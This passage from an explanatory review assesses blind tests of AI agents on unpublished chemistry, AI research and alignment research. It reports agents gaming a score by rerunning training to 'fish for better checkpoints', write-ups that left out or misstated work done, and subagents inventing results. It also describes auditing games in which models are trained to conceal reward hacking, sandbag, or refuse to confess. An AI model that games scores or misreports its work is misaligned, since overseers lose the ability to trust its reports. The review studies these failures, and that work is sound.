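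Agents could not succeed on the private tasks through recall or a forbidden search, as they might have on the public ones, because the results were not online and no model could have trained on them. Successful agents had to rely on other sources, such as general knowledge, calculation or published experiments of a similar kind. Tu and colleagues also chose these experiments without using model scores. Twelve of the 13 configurations ranked them significantly better than chance. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, completed only two of the 16 tasks, scoring about 0.95 on one and −0.52 on the other.

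This shows that current agents have some ability to predict unpublished results, but it is uneven. Two tasks involved the same kind of battery electrolyte, a lithium salt dissolved in different solvents. In one, all 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at ranking the solutions by conductivity. In the other, they had to rank the solutions by electrochemical window, the range of voltages that a solution withstands, and the 12 configurations with a score got between −0.55 and 0.07. Conductivity probably depends more directly on well-known properties of the solvents, such as how easily they flow. If so, the agents did well on conductivity by applying published facts closely related to the answer. That is useful to a battery chemist, but it is not evidence that the agents can predict unfamiliar chemistry.

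The sample is also smaller than the count of 16 tasks suggests, because the tasks come from only four series of experiments. Eight of them concern one campaign to engineer nanobodies (small antibodies) against the coronavirus spike protein. These eight cover only four sets of nanobodies, since agents ranked the nanobodies in each set once by how well they bind the spike protein and once by how much of each the host cells produce. Three more tasks concern variants of a single antibody. Scores on tasks that share the same molecules may not be independent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the agents beat chance on these four series than they are for any claim about laboratory science as a whole.

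The private tasks do not confirm the public ranking either. Qwen3.8-Max, last on the public tasks, averaged 0.392 on the private ones, above both configurations of GPT-6 Astra. This does not establish that recall had raised Astra's public scores, because a safety block kept Astra from four of the nanobody tasks, the intervals around the private means are wide, and no two configurations differed significantly. Testing for recall would require public and private tasks of the same kind and a baseline run on both.

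### Planning routes to unpublished molecules

In total synthesis, chemists build a complex natural molecule from simple ones, and they have to decide which reactions to run rather than rank a fixed list of experiments. They usually plan backwards, breaking the target into smaller pieces until they reach something they can buy. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this skill. Three professors provided four targets from work that their laboratories had not published.

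| Professor | Target | The group's own synthesis | Steps in the models' routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Burns, Stanford | GDGT-4, a membrane lipid with a 68-membered ring | Completed | 29 to 35 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | Triconnarin D, a natural product | Completed | 27 to 31 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | An intermediate with two rings | In progress | 10 to 15 |
| Sarah Reisman, Caltech | A compound with four rings, structure withheld | Nearly completed | 26 to 29 |

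The three models were Claude Mythos 5.1 and early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each received a picture of the target and the same prompt, and had one attempt. The models could run code but had no access to the internet, the literature or databases of reactions. All 12 runs produced a complete route, in 26 to 84 minutes. The professors judged the routes without knowing which model had written each one.

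Burns compared the routes to the first plans he expects from "early-year grad students", and Newhouse placed them "at the level of a first-year graduate student in synthetic chemistry". Reisman thought the model could help with the kind of synthesis her group does. Kamber reports that several of the routes to Burns's and Reisman's targets included chemistry that the professor's own group had tried or looked into. Some of the steps that these two professors doubted were ones the models had flagged as likely points of failure.

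The routes to GDGT-4 were long, and in the Newhouse and Reisman tests the models kept to well-established reactions. Those two tests therefore do not show whether the models can find an unusual shortcut, which is often what makes a synthesis worth publishing. A match with the group's own chemistry is also less surprising when the models use standard reactions.

The verdicts are expert opinions about plans, although the professors could check some steps against their groups' laboratory experience. This limitation matters for long routes. If each step had a 95% chance of working as planned, all 30 steps of a route would work only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), so even a route that a professor found plausible at every step would probably need changes. Someone has to run the reactions to confirm that a synthesis works, whereas careful reading can be enough to check a mathematical proof.

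A single attempt per target also gives little indication of how much the routes would vary between attempts. In Science Prediction Universe, five runs by GPT-6 Astra on one task about underwater adhesives scored from 0.238 to 0.975. Hiding the models' names prevented the professors from favoring one Claude model over another, but it could not correct for their expectations of AI in general. Burns and Newhouse likened the models to graduate students, and mixing in routes by such students, in the same format, would have allowed a direct comparison.

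The company that makes the models ran the test and published the results on 9 November 2026, the day it launched Mythos 5.2. Outsiders may find the test hard to repeat because the public version of Opus 5.5 refused most of the chemistry tasks in Science Prediction Universe.

Anthropic has published stronger evidence in areas where measurement takes less work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude models designed proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories tested them. Carrying out 12 long syntheses would take far more work. A less laborious test could have the models predict which of the reactions already tried by the professors' groups had failed, then check the predictions against the groups' notebooks.

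## AI agents repeating unpublished AI research

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so an agent can carry out a whole study itself, whereas a chemist has to run the reactions in a planned synthesis. The agent can choose an approach, write the code, train the models and write the paper. The paper is harder to judge than a proof or a ranking, because it can be free of errors and still not be worth publishing.

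### Peer review as a test

Some developers test their systems by submitting papers the systems wrote to scientific conferences, where reviewers don't know whether a person or an AI wrote them. In 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed to do beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript.

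Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such acceptances are weak evidence. Peer review at AI conferences is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such conferences reject most papers, so this disagreement affects a large share of the acceptances. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 24, each has accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its choices. Reviewers also often work outside their specialty, and NeurIPS does not expect them to check every line.

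Noise in peer review favors developers who submit many papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). An agent can write more papers with little effort, and developers don't have to disclose rejections. OpenAI similarly did not say how many mathematics problems it had tried before presenting ten solutions. Sakana AI's result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is public, but one success in three is weak evidence of how often the system does good work.

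Automated reviewers cost less than human reviewers, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

### Two shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried another approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then judge the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The paper's findings are not online, and the judges have spent months on the same question.

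Both papers they used were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One, which they call Personas, came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits, and measure and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, TabPFN, came from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto. It is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records, and whose accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they have seen. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, using a distinctive property of these models.

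The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set computing budgets they thought large enough for a substantial answer. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and work for days. It had its own virtual computer, open access to the web, $3,000 to spend on calls to Anthropic's models, and additional credit for graphics processors (GPUs). It could hand work to subagents and check its remaining time and money at any moment. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it using a NeurIPS form, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

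People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable. The original authors then gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
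| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey by Kirgis and colleagues before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The judges also found a few minor results interesting. For example, other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave broadly, but the Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

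### Why the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failings in the agents' logs, including poor judgement about what counts as good evidence. The TabPFN agent tested six approaches on artificially altered data and dismissed all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no alarm could gain anything from the special features of these models. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's alternative used only the models' predictions, and it beat two published methods on the artificial data. Its AUROC (the chance of rating a harmful change above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing) was 0.76 on the artificial data but only 0.60 on real changes. The agent did not compare it with the published methods on the real changes.

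The agents also failed to backtrack. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. When a test undermined its main claim, it started building a paper around the negative result instead of going back to the other two methods. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.

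Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human judges later made. But they listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting over. Kirgis and colleagues count this as a lack of creative problem-solving. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between the agents' ability to judge research and their ability to produce it, but acknowledge that a reviewer who rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, because both papers were bad.

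The remaining failings were poor use of resources and a tendency to forget instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To find out whether the poor results came from the model or from OpenClaw, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. Sol had the same budgets but spent its $3,000 too quickly, using it up in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. Since the first model spent too little and Sol spent too fast, the budget alone probably doesn't explain the poor papers.

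More capable models may still do better. Before the main experiments, Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on both questions without its reasoning mode, and the resulting papers were so much worse that the team did not send them to the original authors. Two questions are also a very small sample, and no successes in two attempts gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to about 0.66 for the success rate on similar questions.

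### Judges with an answer of their own

The agents could not see the human answers, but the judges knew that an AI had written the papers. The judges had also spent months on their own answers and might have undervalued a different approach. Nguyen and David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, also co-authored the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser belongs to both the evaluation's core team and the team behind the original TabPFN paper. Some core team members are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is not imminent, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias.

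They reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and that other experts can check this from the reviews and logs they released. At publication, outsiders could fully check only Personas, because the human TabPFN paper was not yet public and the agent's version also had to stay private.

The reply is convincing for these two papers. The page limit and the fall from 0.76 to 0.60 are matters of fact, and AI reviewers with no answer of their own made many of the same criticisms. The judges said their own early ideas resembled the agents' first hypotheses, so they were not simply rejecting an unfamiliar approach.

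Bias would matter more if a paper were borderline, or if an agent found a good answer its judges had not thought of. First Proof's referees passed a solution that differed from the human proof, but they had a precise question to check it against. In a shadow evaluation, outside experts could score the human paper and the agent's paper without knowing which was which. The human papers' scores would also provide a baseline, since NeurIPS might have rejected those papers too.

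The study also lacks a human baseline, because nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors had far more time and used many more GPU hours. They reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the judges objected mainly to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. A longer deadline is therefore unlikely to have saved these papers, but this does not show how well a person would have done in six days.

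### A hidden training method

Epoch AI avoided the problem of taste by using a numerical target. It asked agents to invent a way of training language models and compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which researchers published in January 2026. When a language model practises on programming or mathematics problems, standard methods usually give it only a score for each attempt, so it gets little information about which part went wrong. Many practice environments also return text, such as an error message. SDPO uses this feedback to make the model its own teacher. It compares the model's predictions for each word of the attempt with and without the feedback, then trains the model to make the improved predictions without it.

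Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. They had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing baseline. They did not have to rediscover SDPO, since any technique that raised the score would count. If B is the baseline's score, H the human method's and A the agent's, then

share of the human gain = (A − B) / (H − B)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 53.5. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in this example. Even that small gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

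The improvements that Epoch AI left out came from chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and both agents repeated nearly identical runs to benefit from this. On average, the best of five runs scores about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation in the example is 1 point, the best of five runs of a useless method would appear to achieve about 12% of SDPO's gain.

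In their logs, both models recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their techniques at length without making clear that these had little effect or were not new. A manager who read only the write-ups could have thought both projects had succeeded.

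Testers can reduce the effect of chance by repeating the final measurement themselves. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which the testers ran each solution 200 times. Averaging 200 runs reduces the random error to about a fourteenth of a single run's. That many runs would be much too expensive for a method that takes hundreds of GPU-hours to run once.

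Sol had behaved better in the shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. This may be because it could report a failure in a paper, whereas Epoch AI's task required a higher score, but one run of each is too little evidence to be sure. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt by any of their agents to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents did invent or misreport results in five cases, but the main agent caught every one.

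Fable 5's failure in Epoch AI's test may understate what the model can do. Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues did not test it. If the same limit applied in Epoch AI's test, it may partly explain the failure.

SDPO is also a high standard. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many other researchers were presumably trying to improve training at the time without finding anything as good. An agent that falls far short of SDPO could still do as well as a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours. Checking this would require giving some researchers the same task.

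### How soon a target expires

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was completing its study. Both had probably trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the code it was given for that name. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can invent a method. About nine months after publication, SDPO no longer worked as a hidden target for the newest models.

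An expired target can still be used to measure how well a model implements a known idea. Astra did not fully match SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The older Fable 5 did not match the original score either, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So in the main test, Fable 5 may have had a good idea and failed to make it work.

Shadow evaluations have the same problem. The Personas paper was public by August 2026, so the training data of later models may include its findings. Evaluators can replace it with new unpublished papers, but a newer model might then score higher only because the questions were easier. One remedy is to also run an older model on each new paper, much as Baker's laboratory entered its old server in CASP14. The older model won't have been trained on the new paper either, but its developer has to keep the model available.

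Results also go out of date because the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluation organization METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. All the models that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI mainly tested now have successors. There is some evidence that the newer models still need supervision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that neither model, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on real tasks from its own work. Those tasks differ from inventing a training method, so they don't show how the newer models would do on a fresh target like SDPO.

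### Problems without a human answer

*Into the Unknown* (2026), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, uses open research problems instead of hidden answers. Its 15 problems come from ten scientists, almost all current or former staff of US national laboratories. Most are in the natural sciences, including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and a few are in machine learning for science. For each problem, a scientist took one of their own papers and proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. All the work can be done in code. About half of the problems have a goal other than a better score on some measure. In one, for example, the goal is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

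Without an answer to compare with, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists what a good follow-up would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their replies into detailed lists of yes-or-no questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to these lists and the task descriptions. A submission has to meet three conditions. It must be honest, so that every number in the paper matches the logs, for example. It must include everything the task requires. And its results must reach the standard that the scientist set. If pₖ is the share of questions under condition k that a submission passes, then

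valid submission: p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1

The agents could read all the requirements in advance. They also had the original paper with its code and data, open web access and no time limit. If an agent stopped, the testers restarted it and asked it to check whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra, also running as an agent, graded each submission four times, and Lee and colleagues averaged its answers.

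Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. A single failed question makes a submission invalid. If there were 20 questions and a submission had a 95% chance of passing each, it would pass all of them only 36% of the time. But at that rate about 48 of the 135 submissions would have been valid, so occasional failures can't explain why none were.

Zero successes in 15 attempts is harder to interpret for any one agent, because the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to about 0.20. A failure may also reflect the problem and not the agent, as with open problems in mathematics, because nobody knows whether these problems can be solved as stated. The scientists thought the problems could lead to publishable papers, but research plans often fail for unforeseen reasons.

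An agent that failed to solve its problem could still have reported accurately what it did, yet 114 submissions failed the honesty condition. Most often, the paper described work the agent had not done, did not match its own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. Only three agents met the condition on any problem: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

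Astra was both the grader and the agent with the best record, and it might have been lenient towards its own work. Human experts could check this by grading a sample of submissions without knowing which agent wrote them. Leniency could have affected the agents' ranking, but it would not explain why Astra found none of its own papers valid.

### Comparing the three tests

| | Shadow evaluation | Epoch AI's hidden method | *Into the Unknown* |
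|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Standard | Expert opinion of the whole paper | Gain of a human method over a baseline | Conditions a scientist set in advance |
| Grader | Authors of the human paper | Measured score, after checks by staff | GPT-6 Astra |
| Computing per attempt | Up to $3,000 of model use, plus GPUs | Up to 3,000 GPU-hours, plus model use | About 14 hours of agent time on average |
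| Work for people | Days of review for each new paper | Checking each result for tricks | Mostly writing the conditions, once |
| Best result | 2 out of 6 | 15% of the human gain | No valid submission |
| Target expires for | Models trained after the paper is public | Models trained on the paper | Models trained after someone solves the problem |

Epoch AI's score is the most objective of the three, but it still required judgement. Staff decided which improvements broke the rules and how to adjust for slower training, and together these decisions lowered Sol's result from 35% to 15%. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists made most of their judgements before seeing any submissions, so they could not change the standard to suit a paper they liked. But a fixed list may miss the value of an unexpected discovery, which a judge in a shadow evaluation could recognize.

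The time and money needed also grow differently as testers add agents. Testing nine agents with a shadow evaluation would require the original authors to review nine papers on the same question, which could take weeks. Once the conditions exist, *Into the Unknown* needs only about 28 minutes of automated grading for each extra submission. Epoch AI could easily choose its target from the published literature, but every attempt may use thousands of dollars' worth of computing and needs a careful check by staff.

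In all three tests, the agents could run long series of experiments and produce something that looked like finished research, but none reached the standard for success. Like Kirgis and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that the agents rarely went back to try another approach and that they reduced the scope of the task on their own. The two teams used different questions and different kinds of grader, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone. The agents' honesty varied much more between the tests, so a good record in one setting is a poor reason to skip the checks in another.

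Agents may still contribute substantially to AI research despite these failures. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear measure of success, and a person could change direction when an approach failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions and how much on well-defined tasks like this one. If it depends mostly on well-defined tasks, agents could greatly speed up AI research while still failing tests like theirs.

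## Blind tests of alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Some of it has results that can be counted. For example, researchers can train a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and count how many still work. Much of the rest concerns rare behavior, models that nobody has built yet, or goals that a model's behavior may not reveal. CASP's organizers can score predictions once a laboratory has measured the protein, but for many claims about alignment, no comparable measurement ever becomes available.

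Rare behavior is the simplest case. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. Even if all 10,000 are harmless, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of dangerous behavior extends to about 1 in 2,600. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would have hundreds of incidents a day.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do serious harm once deployed, and they can't safely deploy it to find out. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and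 then have to judge how far the results carry over. In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such misjudgements, but here an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake.

Researchers can still run blind tests by planting a flaw in a model so that they know the answer, asking for forecasts of experiments that someone will run, or choosing an alignment problem whose results can be scored.

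### Auditing games

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises naturally, the truth about it is often unknown. Many researchers therefore train a flaw into a model on purpose. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it, and the organizers compare their findings with the planted flaw.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewards it and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes in four attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.30 to 0.95 for the success rate, so the game showed that an audit can succeed but provided little evidence about how often. In another 2025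 game, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each of them one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, they combined two methods of planting it, example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it, with two methods of training the model not to confess.

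The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
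| Target writes the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Investigator dictates how answers begin, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. Targets whose internal activity had been shifted towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Other tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored. One tool let the investigator have the target continue raw text, but when the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

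How the flaw was planted mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On these models, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group could greatly overestimate it.

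The scoring is also generous, because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses and every target has a planted flaw. A company auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a flaw. Suppose 50 models out of 1,000 have a hidden flaw, and an auditor detects 58% of the flaws but also reports a flaw in 20% of the sound models. It would make 29 correct reports and 190 false ones, so only 13% of its reports would be right. Measuring the rate of false alarms would require including models without a planted flaw.

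AuditBench will also stop being a blind test as newer models learn about it, because its test models, their training data and the list of behaviors are public. An auditor that had memorized the list could pick ten of the 14 behaviors at random and include the correct one 71% of the time, which is better than the best tool in the table. Organizers have to keep planting new behaviors, though this is much easier than finding new proteins for CASP.

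### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The most serious objection to these games is that success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Some of these models had lost the ability to explain themselves, so auditors learned nothing by asking for their reasons. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with a gentler method that compares better and worse answers, which largely restored the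 models' general abilities. The more a model recovered, the easier it became to detect its rule with the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its inner layers.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from another collection, where success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. These are correlations, and the training method could have affected both separately. But they make it hard to say whether planted flaws are too easy or too hard overall.

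Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted model still behaves like the original in other respects. They also propose blending the two models:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The model has none of the planted behavior at q = 0 and all of it at q = 1. A value in between can keep most of the behavior with less damage. This makes the planted model more realistic, but planted flaws can still only represent kinds of failure that someone has already imagined.

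As a partial check, researchers could run auditors on older models whose natural flaws were discovered only after release, although the auditors might have read about those flaws.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Researchers have to choose which ideas to try, and a forecast of the outcome can be scored once someone has run the experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. In one example, the task is to predict which of two jailbreaking methods works better on most of three benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs had at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. They trained the model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search only for papers from before that date.

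The resulting system chose the better idea 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language models, for which the researchers also had human forecasts, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority view of five experts 48.9%. The experts did about as well as guessing, though they spent only nine minutes on each answer. With only 45 pairs, the Wilson intervals are about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts, so the size of the system's lead is very uncertain.

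Models without the special training scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as random guessing. But the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so these models may have had a little skill.

The strictest part of the study used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and none of the ideas was online. The system was right on 63.6% of the comparisons. The 95% Wilson interval is about 47% to 78%, which includes 50%, so this result alone doesn't rule out luck. The comparisons also covered only new ways of prompting language models. The method would suit alignment ideas that can be tested with a benchmark, but it depends on the benchmark measuring the right thing.

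### Agents that forecast their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had agents choose experiments as well as predict their results. Six models each read seven language-processing papers that had been public for at most a few months. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result to pass, stated the probability of passing, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and got results for 412. Nobody knew the results when the models made their forecasts, and the agents could not improve their records by dropping experiments.

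The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always predicting the success rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well, so the agents' own reading and literature searches had no detectable benefit.

Letting agents set their own thresholds makes their scores hard to compare. Four agents proposed nearly the same experiment about prediction errors in a language model. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 points and failed, even though reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. The threshold also affects the Brier score. If a share p of an agent's experiments pass, always forecasting p gives a baseline score of p(1 − p). GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 20%, which gives a baseline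 of 0.16, and it scored 0.120. Claude Fable 5.1 had a pass rate of 55%, which gives a baseline of about 0.25, and it scored 0.222. Astra still did better relative to its baseline, but much of the gap between 0.120 and 0.222 comes from Astra's stricter thresholds. Contest organizers could avoid this by setting the thresholds themselves.

The rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and always picking the first one on the list did about as well. The auditors were also AI models, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison.

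### Completing a safety paper

Finished papers can also supply the answers for a blind test. In a small experiment from August 2026, researchers took four recent alignment papers, removed everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all eight missing experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. All five missed experiments concerned a training technique that the paper had connected to its main finding. A low score does not prove poor judgement, because a model could propose good experiments that were not in the paper.

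The researchers had trouble checking for memorization. They first asked each model whether it recognized the shortened paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for one that came out in December 2025, two months after the model's release. They then gave the models only the titles and asked for the authors' surnames. No model could name an author of the December paper. Three models named four of the five authors of another, but the same people had written a well-known earlier paper on the subject, so this could have been a good guess. It would be more reliable to ask for details of the findings and compare the answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen the paper.

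Many research decisions have no finished paper to compare with. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Agreement with researchers is a weak substitute for a result, though. In the forecasting study by Wen and colleagues, the majority vote of five experts was no better than chance at picking the idea that worked.

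### Automated researchers on a scored problem

Agents can also do alignment research themselves if the problem has a score. Jiaxin Wen later worked with Anthropic on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the score is the performance gap recovered. If W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and S its accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher, then

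performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so it scores 15/20 = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of questions about which of two chat responses people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods and had far less time in total.

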